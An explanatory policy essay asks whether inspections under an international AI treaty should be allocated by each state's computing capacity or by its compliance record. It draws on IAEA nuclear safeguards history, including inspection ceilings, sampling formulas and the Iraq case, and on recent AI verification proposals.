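# Should AI treaty inspections follow a country's computing capacity or its record?

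## Inspection effort and the two ways of dividing it

A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence would need a way to check that its members comply. One way is an inspectorate, an international body whose staff visit data centres, examine equipment and records, and report what they find. Its budget and number of inspectors would be fixed, while some member states would have hundreds of thousands of AI chips and others almost none. Time spent inspecting one country is not available for the others, so the inspectorate needs a rule for dividing its inspection effort, meaning the time and other resources it spends on verifying one state or site.

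Capacity-based allocation gives each state inspection effort in proportion to its installed compute, regardless of which state it is. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, which counts chips of different kinds by their performance relative to one Nvidia H100. If the inspectorate has *E* inspection days a year, and a state has *c* of the total capacity *C* of all members, that state gets *E* × *c*/*C* days.

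Under state-level judgment, the inspectorate divides its effort according to an overall assessment of each state, which covers its compliance record and openness to inspectors as well as its installed capacity. No single formula captures this assessment. The simplest version multiplies each state's capacity *c* by a weight *w* that the assessors choose, and divides inspection days in proportion to *w* × *c*.

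Suppose an inspectorate has 1,000 inspection days a year to divide between two hypothetical states, Arden and Belvar. Arden has 950,000 H100-equivalents and has answered every question inspectors have asked. Belvar has 50,000, has twice opened a data centre without declaring it, and tends to keep inspectors waiting at the gate.

| Rule | Days in Arden | Days in Belvar |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity alone | 950 | 50 |
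| Judgment, Belvar's weight 5 times Arden's | 792 | 208 |
| Judgment, Belvar's weight 10 times Arden's | 655 | 345 |
| Judgment, Belvar's weight 20 times Arden's | 487 | 513 |

If inspection days are divided by capacity alone, each state gets one day per 1,000 H100-equivalents. With a tenfold weight, Arden gets one day per 1,450 and Belvar one per 145. Anyone with the declared chip counts can recompute the top row. The other rows depend on the weight, which someone has to choose, and Belvar will certainly ask who chose it.

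### What there would be to inspect

What inspectors look for depends on what the treaty limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its *Summary* of verification methods covers three possible aims, which are tracking where AI chips are, confirming that nobody uses them for very large training runs (the computation that produces a model), and certifying tests of finished models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a wider range of rules, including limits on military use and requirements to share benefits. In one of their examples, developers must test whether a new model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. They also caution that a state can comply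 with a technical rule, such as a ceiling on training operations, without reducing the danger. A ceiling on training ties inspection effort closely to the number of chips a country has, whereas a rule about how states use finished models could make a country with few chips as important to inspect as one with many.

Most proposals nevertheless start from compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons. Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, takes huge amounts of compute, which roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Large clusters of chips are physical and therefore easier to detect than data or algorithms. Chips cannot be copied, so governments can restrict access to them. Their capacity can be measured, for example in operations per second. Finally, few companies are involved, and TSMC alone makes about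 90% of the most advanced AI chips. However, compute is only a proxy for what an AI system can do, and MIRI calls it an imperfect one. Most chips that run models can also train them, and close monitoring of large data centres gives anyone who wants to cheat a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also points out that developers can rent capacity abroad. This complicates any rule that allocates inspections by country, because the chips are then in one country and the people using them in another.

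At a data centre, inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering, audit security and install cameras. MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately with current technology, if states agree to let inspectors in. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Operators could keep logs, and inspectors could re-run a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. Power draw and network traffic offer further clues, since large training runs need fast connections between chips. Baker and colleagues would add staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. They rate the measures that rely on people as the most ready, and expect that states could get around the technical ones until much more research and development is done. In the near term, verification would therefore depend heavily on inspectors' time, which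 is the resource in dispute. Inspectors need longer to count chips in a country that has more of them, but an interview takes about as long in Belvar as in Arden.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute entered into force in 1957, has the longest experience of dividing inspectors among states. It uses measures called safeguards to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The model text for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Each agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control.

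The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a lighter arrangement. Each lists eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses some of them to safeguard. An AI treaty would probably be aimed first at the United States and China, and neither has ever been under comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA learned what it knows about dividing its effort mostly from inspecting other countries.

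Declared material and activities are those that a state has reported to the IAEA. Undeclared ones, as the IAEA (2022) defines them in its safeguards glossary, are those that the state had a duty to report and did not. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, inspectors have three objectives:

- to detect the diversion of declared material from declared facilities;
- to detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, for instance when an operator slips extra uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium;
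- to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

AI verification divides in much the same way. Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use may be a secret job at a known data centre or a data centre that nobody has reported. The distinction matters for allocation because a rule based on capacity can count only the capacity the inspectorate knows about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under safeguards, and discoveries of that kind later led the IAEA to the "state-level concept", which means planning safeguards for a state as a whole.

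Two IAEA units recur throughout the debate. The significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. It sets the scale of what inspectors try to detect. An AI treaty would need a counterpart, perhaps the number of chips sufficient for a forbidden training run. The person-day of inspection measures effort. It is one day on which one inspector has access to a facility, for at most eight hours. Three inspectors at a plant for two days make six person-days.

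A formula in the IAEA glossary connects the size of a stock to the work of checking it. Suppose a state declares *N* similar items, and would have to falsify at least *D* of them to divert an amount that matters. If the inspectors will accept a probability *β* of missing the diversion, the number of items they must check at random is approximately

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up.

If the amount that matters is 1,000 chips, the accepted risk of a miss is 5%, and each H100-equivalent counts as one physical chip, inspectors would have to check 2,842 chips in Arden and 150 in Belvar. The ratio is about 19 to 1, the same as the ratio of the two stocks, because *D* is the same in both countries, so the sample grows in proportion to *N*. Effort therefore has to be roughly proportional to capacity to give an equal chance of catching the same diversion from declared stocks. The formula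 ignores measurement error, and chips in one building are quicker to check than the same number spread across twenty. The formula does not apply to a hidden data centre, because its chips are not counted in *N*.

The IAEA's totals suggest how much an established inspectorate can do. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, at a similar number of sites. That is roughly eleven days per site per year, though calendar days do not convert directly to person-days. The average does not show how unevenly the days are distributed, which is the issue here.

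### How intense is an inspection?

Person-days measure only the time inspectors spend. An inspector allowed to walk through one hall on a week's notice achieves less in a day than one allowed to open any server rack on two hours' notice. "Intensity" therefore covers how many kinds of check a treaty provides, how deep the inspectors' access goes, how often they come and how long they stay.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to express part of this as one number. Using a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, they gave each of 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables. By default, the number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights (2.0 each), followed by how automatically an inspection is triggered and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5 each). The independence of the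 inspectors and provisions for states' own technical monitoring, such as satellites, have lower weights.

Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed with 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers a weapon at least as frightening but has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 18.82. On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more than treaties on low-risk ones, but there were so many exceptions that Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to politics. The American and Soviet governments had equal reason and ability to demand thorough checks of each other. Agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous, which is discouraging for an AI treaty with wide membership.

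The score is a first attempt, produced at a two-day research event in April 2026, and users of the accompanying online tool can change the ranking by adjusting the weights. A larger gap for allocating inspections is that the six variables include neither the frequency of inspections nor the number of days. The scores also compare treaties rather than states under the same treaty, so they cannot show whether Belvar faces stricter inspections than Arden. The work is still useful here for its emphasis on access and triggers. An inspectorate that distrusted Belvar could leave it at 50 days and ask for wider access or shorter notice instead, so a state's record might affect the kind of inspection it gets as well as the amount.

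The frequency of inspections can decide whether there is a treaty at all. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the distance between the United States and the Soviet Union on a comprehensive nuclear test ban could be summed up in a single number, how many on-site inspections a year each would accept.

### Where AI diplomacy stands

No AI treaty with inspections was in force in October 2026, and news reports up to early December described only talks and voluntary steps. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open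 a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He did not mention inspections or limits on AI development.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that understanding. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so an international inspectorate with American participation seems unlikely soon.

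Other commitments involve outside scrutiny or more countries, but none is a treaty with inspections. Six American companies agreed under a White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That accord is between one government and its own firms. Canada, Japan, Norway and several other governments support a French-led declaration on information sharing and early warning of serious incidents. It is non-binding, and a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* expects little from it for that reason.

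Research on verification is further along than the diplomacy, but it seldom directly addresses how to divide inspectors among states. Most of it concerns techniques. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, discusses verification between two countries through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. Allocation is a minor problem in a two-party agreement, since each side can insist on the same inspections that it accepts. It becomes serious when dozens of states of very different sizes share one inspectorate. The organisations with experience of that are the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, so much of the argument for either rule has to draw on their history.

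## The case for letting effort follow capacity

People who favour capacity-based allocation want an inspectorate to treat states alike, regardless of who governs them or how well they get on with their neighbours. Governments would know roughly how much inspection they were accepting before they signed. Their diplomats would gain little by lobbying the inspectorate, because its staff would have little to decide. A visit would imply no accusation, since every state with enough chips would get them. Most inspectors would go where most of the computing power is, because a violation could do the most harm there.

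### What the non-nuclear states asked for

Governments argued for equal treatment and for limits fixed in advance when they negotiated nuclear inspections around 1970. Scheinman (2005), in *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, describes the worries of industrial countries that were about to renounce nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards from which the nuclear-weapon states were exempt. Their governments could accept unequal treatment on weapons, partly because many of them had American protection. They would not accept it in civilian industry, where their companies expected to compete with firms from the nuclear-weapon states.

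They therefore wanted a cap on how often inspectors could come, less discretion for the inspectorate and protection for commercial secrets. Several of them thought the existing system gave the IAEA too much discretion, permitted too many visits to some kinds of plant and let inspectors see too much. The IAEA's powers were sweeping on paper, since its statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data". The negotiated model agreement confined routine visits to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA agree on beforehand. It also favoured instruments over inspectors where instruments were sufficient.

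According to Scheinman, the nuclear-weapon states later volunteered facilities for safeguards mainly to blunt the charge of unfair discrimination. The United States and Britain offered all their civilian plants, while France, China and Russia offered only particular ones. An AI treaty that divided inspection effort strictly by chips would reverse the nuclear pattern by sending most of the inspectors to the United States and China. Smaller states would find that easy to accept, but Washington and Beijing might not, and a treaty without them would achieve little.

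Routine inspections don't imply an accusation, as Scheinman's comparison with bank audits shows. When auditors arrive in the usual month, nobody concludes that the bank has been stealing, but an unscheduled audit can raise that suspicion. The nuclear equivalent of an unscheduled audit is the special inspection, which the IAEA can seek when a state's explanations and the routine visits do not give it enough information. Scheinman reports that, apart from rare cases in which a state itself asked for one, the IAEA did not invoke this power until 1993, in North Korea. He explains that no situation had required it, and that inspectors and states usually cleared up discrepancies together. But Iraq was running a secret programme for part of that time, so the inspectors saw no reason to ask partly because they lacked information.

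A supporter of capacity-based allocation could add that a special inspection is hard to request because the request makes a suspicion public. Raising Belvar's inspection time from 50 days to 345 because of its record would also show every other treaty member, every year, that Belvar is under suspicion.

### The ceilings on routine inspection

Negotiators responded to the demand for limits by writing formulas into the model agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Paragraph 80 limits the routine inspection a state must accept each year. The limit depends on the kind of facility and, for some kinds, on *E*, the greater of the facility's stock of nuclear material and its annual throughput.

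*E* is measured in effective kilograms, which weight material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg enriched to 90% counts as 81 and 100 kg enriched to 4% counts as 0.16. The same weights apply to every state. Negotiators of an AI treaty could do something similar, for example by giving chips with fast connections to one another more weight than isolated ones.

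A person-year is 300 person-days, which gives these yearly ceilings:

| Kind of facility | Ceiling | Person-days if *E* = 100 | Person-days if *E* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 1/6 person-year | 50 | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √*E* person-days, but never below 1.5 person-years | 450 | 600 |
| Any other facility | 1/3 person-year + 0.4 × *E* person-days | 140 | 260 |

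For a plutonium plant with *E* = 100, the formula alone gives 300 person-days, so the minimum of 450 applies instead. Above *E* = 225, the formula sets the ceiling, which doubles when the amount of material quadruples. In the bottom row, the ceiling is 100 person-days plus 0.4 of a person-day for each effective kilogram. For very small facilities, where *E* is five or less, paragraph 79 permits at most one routine inspection a year.

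A country's overall ceiling is the sum of the ceilings for its facilities. A country with ten reactors, a fuel factory and a plutonium plant, the last two each with *E* = 400, would have to accept at most 500 + 260 + 600 = 1,360 person-days a year. The total would be the same for any country with those facilities, and a government could calculate it before signing.

A plant manager can plan for fifty days of inspection but doesn't know the dates, and so can't prepare the plant for a particular day. Inspectors normally give a week's notice of a routine visit, or 24 hours at the plants in the middle row of the table. They may also make some routine visits, chosen at random, without notice, though where practicable they tell the state in general terms when to expect them.

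Fixed ceilings also leave governments less to lobby about, though a state can still turn down an inspector the IAEA proposes, or ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are focusing unduly on particular facilities. It can also agree on a different ceiling with the IAEA if the agency's Board of Governors, through which member states oversee its work, finds the change reasonable. Under an AI treaty, governments would probably argue about the inputs instead, such as which chips count and whether those at military sites belong in the total. They would have most of those arguments once, during negotiations, rather than arguing each year about one another's reputations.

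The figures in paragraph 80 are maximums. Paragraph 78 obliges the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require, and paragraph 81 contains the criteria for deciding how many visits a facility actually gets, how long they last and how thorough they are. Some of these criteria concern the material and the plant. Others concern the whole country:

- how effective the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material is, and whether plant operators are independent of the officials who run it;
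- how promptly the state sends its reports, and how well they agree with what inspectors find;
- how much material the accounts cannot explain;
- what kinds of nuclear facilities the country has, and how far its industry depends on material from abroad.

Under the nuclear model, inspection effort therefore never followed capacity alone. Two countries with identical plants could receive different amounts of inspection because one kept better records. Inspectors could assess most of the paragraph's criteria from paperwork and their own measurements. None of the criteria refers to a government's alliances or intentions, although the wording allows for criteria beyond those listed.

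Good accounts might bring a state fewer routine inspections, but bad accounts could not push the number above the ceiling set by its facilities. To go further, the IAEA had to treat the visit as a special inspection and consult the state first. This arrangement would suit Belvar, because the only consequence of its late reporting would be losing the reduction in routine inspections that Arden gets.

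### The Safeguards Criteria

Ceilings on inspection protect the inspected state, but they do not determine how to divide limited inspection time among states. If an inspectorate has 1,000 person-days and its members' ceilings add up to 3,000, it still has to decide how many days each member gets. The IAEA needed a rule for what its inspectors had to do, as well as a limit on how much they could do.

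The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned safeguards plant by plant from the beginning. Scheinman recounts that it started with small, simple facilities and took on more complicated ones as the need arose, so that by 1968 it had methods for every kind of facility except enrichment plants. It later consolidated this practice in a rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria, which specified the checks inspectors had to make at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly.

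Two goals shaped the schedule. Inspectors had to be able to notice if a significant quantity of material (8 kg for plutonium) went missing, and they had to notice in time. The deadline was about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It was three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to turn these materials into a weapon.

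A plutonium plant thus faced much the same checklist in any country, and the inspection effort in a country was largely the sum of its plants' checklists. In practice this was close to allocating effort by capacity, though it followed the type and number of plants as much as the amount of nuclear material inside them. The checklists had an administrative advantage, because an IAEA manager could see whether inspectors had completed the list and a government could see whether they had asked for more than it required. The countries with the largest civilian nuclear industries received the most visits, which became the main complaint against the system.

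### What a square root would do to chips

Paragraph 80 contains no explanation of the square root in the formula for plutonium plants. One plausible reason is that part of the work, such as going through the records, takes about as long for a large stock as for a small one. The same may be true of data centres, so the formula is worth trying on two hypothetical states, one with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and the other with 10,000. Their shares of 1,000 inspection days would be as follows:

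| Rule | Days in the larger state | Days in the smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to capacity | 990 | 10 |
| Proportional to the square root of capacity | 909 | 91 |
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 |

A state with a hundred times as much compute as another gets ten times as much inspection, so the smaller state gets ten times as much inspection per chip.

That attention can leave inspectors less likely to notice a diversion in the larger state. Under the assumptions used with the sampling formula in the previous section, inspectors have to check 30 chips in the smaller state for a 95% chance of noticing the loss of 1,000. If they check only ten times as many in the larger state, their chance of noticing the same loss there falls to about 26%. To avoid this, they would have to check each chip about ten times faster in the larger state. That may be possible in a single enormous hall with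 uniform racks, but it is much less likely across dozens of sites.

The number of sites also changes the result. The nuclear formula applies to each plant separately, but the table applies it to each state's total. Suppose the larger state spreads its chips evenly over 100 data centres, each the size of the smaller state's only one. If the formula applies to each data centre, each gets the same allowance and the split returns to 990 and 10. Operators would then have a reason to concentrate their chips, since fewer sites would mean less inspection.

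Allocating inspection days by the square root of national capacity gives Arden 813 days and Belvar 187. Weighting Belvar's capacity fivefold because of its record gave 792 and 208. The square root moves nearly as much inspection to Belvar without anyone having to raise its undeclared data centres. But a state of Belvar's size with a clean record would get the same increase. The choice between proportional shares and square roots also favours some governments over others, and each knows how many chips it has, so it can work out which formula would bring it fewer inspections.

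### Capacity in proposals for AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose a treaty in which obligations depend on the size of a group of chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Any set of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or networked together, would be a "covered chip cluster". States would have to put every such cluster in a declared facility, register it with the coalition's technical body within 120 days and accept continuous verification on site.

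Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many by accident. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 16 chips need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a cheat who stayed below 16 would need even longer.

Article VII of the draft allows verification to differ between clusters. The technical body would consider how likely a cluster is to run AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that large data centres that previously trained frontier models might need closer monitoring, because they could contribute most to forbidden training. Military and intelligence sites might get less invasive checks, to make the agreement easier to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that differing protocols could damage the agreement if states regard them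 as unfair.

Article VII contains no formula for dividing inspectors among countries, so the claim that effort would follow capacity is an inference. It is based on the fact that a state with more covered clusters would have more places under continuous watch. But effort might follow the number of clusters more closely than the number of chips, because a cluster of 20 H100-equivalents and one of 200,000 both count as covered clusters. The technical body could also tell states to consolidate their chips into fewer facilities, which would reduce inspectors' work without reducing capacity.

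Scher and colleagues come closer to ranking sites by size in an alternative timetable. States might have ten days to declare and centralise their data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another thirty for those with more than 10,000. This would suit verifiers who are still building their ability to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give states more time to hide chips.

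A state's conduct still matters under the draft. The coalition's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, if it had credible information about dangerous activity. Each state would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, whatever its capacity. If the Council found a violation, it could require additional monitoring. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either government could apparently block a challenge inspection on its own territory. The draft would therefore treat states more equally in routine checks than in investigations of suspected dangerous activity.

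In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) would send inspectors to far fewer places. He outlines an International AI Agency that would start with shared tests and standards, move on to remote monitoring and only then try out inspections. He argues that inspections should focus on only the largest clusters and should protect trade secrets. Inspectors might, for instance, check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

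Belfield assumes that the most advanced models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, perhaps tens of millions of H100-equivalents for a single run by 2030. If so, international oversight can concentrate on five to ten very large companies. He accepts that advances in distributed training, which splits a run among many sites, would weaken his proposals.

Belfield's recommendation concerns clusters. The obvious inference, though he does not state it, is that states without very large clusters would get no data-centre inspections. Cluster size would determine which states are inspected, but a state's compliance would still affect whether it could build up capacity, because members of his proposed Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not been found compliant with the agency's standards. Belfield also thinks an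 agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, so the equal treatment would probably apply only among allies.

The schemes' different purposes explain much of the very wide gap between inspecting everything above 16 H100-equivalents and inspecting only the largest clusters. Belfield wants to license and supervise frontier training, which companies would still do openly in their biggest data centres. Scher and colleagues want to stop frontier training, and a ban would push violators towards smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would also exclude sites that cannot support a large training run. But they expect violators of a ban to use perhaps 5,000 chips at each site, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

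If inspectors visited only clusters above a high cut-off, such as 20,000 H100-equivalents, Belvar could avoid all visits by dividing its 50,000 among ten sites. Proportional allocation would still give it 50 days of inspection.

How closely capacity matches potential harm depends on where the treaty sets its limit. If larger clusters ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, Arden could pass a limit of 10^24 operations in about eighteen minutes and Belvar in under six hours. Either could break the treaty between two visits, so Arden's nineteenfold advantage in chips would be a poor reason to give it nineteen times the attention. With a limit a thousand times higher, Arden would need twelve days and Belvar almost eight months, so inspectors would have good reason to spend most of their time in Arden.

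## The complaint that inspectors spent their time in Japan and Germany

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its civilian sites. Critics in Washington asked where the inspectors had been. They had spent much of their time in Japan, Germany and Canada.

In *Controlling the Bomb*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Cropsey (1993) complained that the IAEA scheduled inspections by the number of nuclear facilities in a country and by how easily inspectors could confirm that their use was peaceful. As a result, Germany and Japan received many inspections and Iraq relatively few. He argued that the danger comes from a government's intentions, and that counting its reactors is a poor way to judge them. He wanted the schedule to take account of each state's compliance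 record, with a minimum number of inspections even for states with spotless records.

Cropsey conceded that Canada, Germany and Japan had more plants than the countries he worried about, and that those plants needed close monitoring. He also complained that inspectors seldom visited India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. That comparison was unfair to the inspectors because India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that India's agreement with the IAEA covers only specific material, equipment and facilities. The IAEA could not have inspected the rest of India's nuclear sites, however many inspectors it had.

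### How large was the share?

Three figures for the combined share of Japan, Germany and Canada date from January 1995 or earlier:

| Date | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | Number of inspections | About 67% |
| Before 1995 | Safeguards resources | 55% |
| January 1995 | Safeguards budget | 46% |

Cropsey's figure of two-thirds came from a telephone interview with an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The other two figures appear in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical issues. The Office took the 55% from earlier work by Scheinman and the 46% from the IAEA's written reply to its questions.

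These numbers measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. If visits to the three countries were shorter or cheaper than average, they could account for two-thirds of the inspections but less than half of the money. For the same reason, the table is not evidence that the share was falling. The IAEA's 46% is the best sourced of the three figures, and it supports a milder version of Cropsey's complaint.

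Even 46% is a large share for three countries. In 1994, when the safeguards budget was $68.6 million, that share would have been nearly $32 million, or more than $10 million per country. The IAEA was inspecting installations in over 40 countries, so it had an average of about $1 million for each of the others.

Member states had also held the budget to almost no real growth since 1985, while Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan were all bringing their nuclear industries under full safeguards. Each plant added took inspectors away from those already under safeguards. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) urged the State Department to press for new safeguards obligations to be exempted from the budget limit, but the IAEA's board did not accept the idea.

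The Office of Technology Assessment also criticised how inspectors divided their effort among types of facility. Most of it went to the facilities with the most nuclear material, which served nuclear power stations. Research reactors got less attention, although they were more likely to be useful to a weapons programme. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake within a single country by spending its time in huge data centres that answer customers' queries and neglecting a small research cluster.

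### Two failures in Iraq

Iraq opened a Soviet-supplied research reactor in 1968 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. In the 1970s France agreed to help it build two more reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The larger one, Osirak, needed highly enriched uranium as fuel, which can also be used in a bomb. IAEA inspectors were visiting Osirak three times a year before Israeli jets destroyed it in June 1981. Under the capacity rule alone, they would have come more often once the reactor was running.

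Iraq's effort to build a nuclear weapon intensified in the late 1980s. Cropsey recounts that in 1989 Western governments found Iraq trying to buy centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In March 1990 an American customs operation led to five arrests in London over bomb triggers meant for Iraq.

The full programme became known only after Iraq lost the war. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its nuclear weapons facilities, and IAEA inspections under the resolution began in May 1991. That summer, inspectors photographed Iraqis removing enrichment equipment from a site at Falluja. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three secret enrichment programmes, each using a different technology. After the deadline, Iraq delivered a further list that revealed secret work on extracting plutonium, and inspectors then found a site missing from that list too. In September they seized more than 45,000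 pages of documents describing the whole programme.

Accounts differ on how close Iraq had come to building a weapon. Cropsey wrote that it was only months away, while the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Iraq would have had enough material within a few years.

Most of this work took place at sites that Iraq had never declared, and more inspection days would have done little to uncover them. Routine inspectors could visit only agreed points at declared facilities, so tripling their visits to Iraq would mostly have meant seeing the same rooms more often. Part of the secret programme was close to the declared research sites, and inspectors who came more often might have noticed something odd, but that chance is a poor basis for designing an inspectorate. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 1991 that no inspection system could "blindly grope for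 undeclared facilities."

Inspectors needed to know where to look and needed permission to go there. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection before the war, but Cropsey thinks it held back for fear of losing its members' support. A shortage of inspectors had little to do with either that fear or the lack of information.

Iraq also cheated at Tuwaitha, which was under safeguards. According to Cropsey, it secretly made small amounts of plutonium there. A different allocation of inspections might have helped in this case. The agreed inspection effort at a reactor was normally no more than 10 or 15 person-days a year, although the legal ceiling for most reactors was 50. The IAEA negotiated the actual effort separately for each facility, so it could have done more if Iraq had agreed.

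But the checks aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, so inspectors might have repeated them many times without noticing much smaller losses. Better methods may matter more than extra visits. GAO reports that after 1992, inspectors in North Korea tested equipment at declared facilities for traces of nuclear material, and the results did not match what the government had told them.

A rule based on compliance also probably would not have sent more inspectors to Iraq in time. The IAEA dates the discovery of Iraq's breach to 1991. Until then, Iraq's formal record gave the agency little reason to single it out. The warnings in 1989 and 1990 came from customs officers and foreign governments, and were about what Iraq was trying to buy. Cropsey treats a state's compliance record and its ambitions as nearly the same thing, but Iraq's ambitions were cause for concern even when its record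 was not.

David Kay proposed a wider set of measures in 1992, including imports of technology with both civilian and military uses, the growth of a state's armed forces, regional tensions and even its human-rights record. Iraq would have scored badly on most of them. But an inspectorate that used them would judge governments on much more than their dealings with inspectors, and would depend on other states to share intelligence.

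Lowering the amount of material that counts as significant would have been a more neutral way to send inspectors to countries like Iraq. The US Department of Energy had declared that 4 kg of plutonium was enough for a weapon, half the IAEA's figure. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a lower threshold would mean more frequent visits to several small facilities in states that held less than one significant quantity under the existing definition. The same threshold would apply to every country, so nobody would have to call Iraq untrustworthy. But a lower threshold would also make inspectors' goals harder to meet at Japan's big plants, increasing the demand for inspectors there too.

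For an AI treaty, Belvar is an easier case than Iraq was, because inspectors have already caught it twice. A state with a hidden data centre like Belvar's and tidy paperwork like Arden's would be harder. It would get few inspections until something went wrong, whether inspections were based on its record or its declared chips. Extra inspection days might expose a forbidden training job in a declared data centre, but to find the hidden one, inspectors would need outside information, such as records of chip sales, and the right to follow it up.

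Inspectors in Iraq had that kind of access after 1991, but only because the country had been defeated. In 1992 they supervised the destruction of nuclear facilities, and the leader of an IAEA team said the programme was "at zero", though the agency warned that Iraq still had the expertise to start again. The results are good evidence for wide access but weaker evidence for reallocating routine inspections, since no country would accept such terms voluntarily.

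### What the trusted countries had to account for

Inspectors spent so much time in Japan and Germany partly because both countries used plutonium in their civilian nuclear programmes. A state that has separated plutonium has done the hardest part of making a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment expected almost a dozen safeguarded facilities to handle plutonium in the 1990s. It cited an estimate that inspecting them would cost the IAEA up to $50 million a year, compared with a total safeguards budget of less than $70 million.

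Checking such plants is difficult even when the operator is honest. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid. Inspectors compare the amount in the plant's books with the amount that they and the operator can measure. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never zero because every measurement has some error.

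Inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they treat a difference as suspicious. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured difference when nothing is missing, a threshold of 1.645*σ* keeps false alarms to 5%. The IAEA's goal is a 90% chance of detecting a diversion, and at this threshold the diversion must be at least 2.93*σ* to meet it. To detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with that probability, inspectors need *σ* to be no more than about 2.7 kg.

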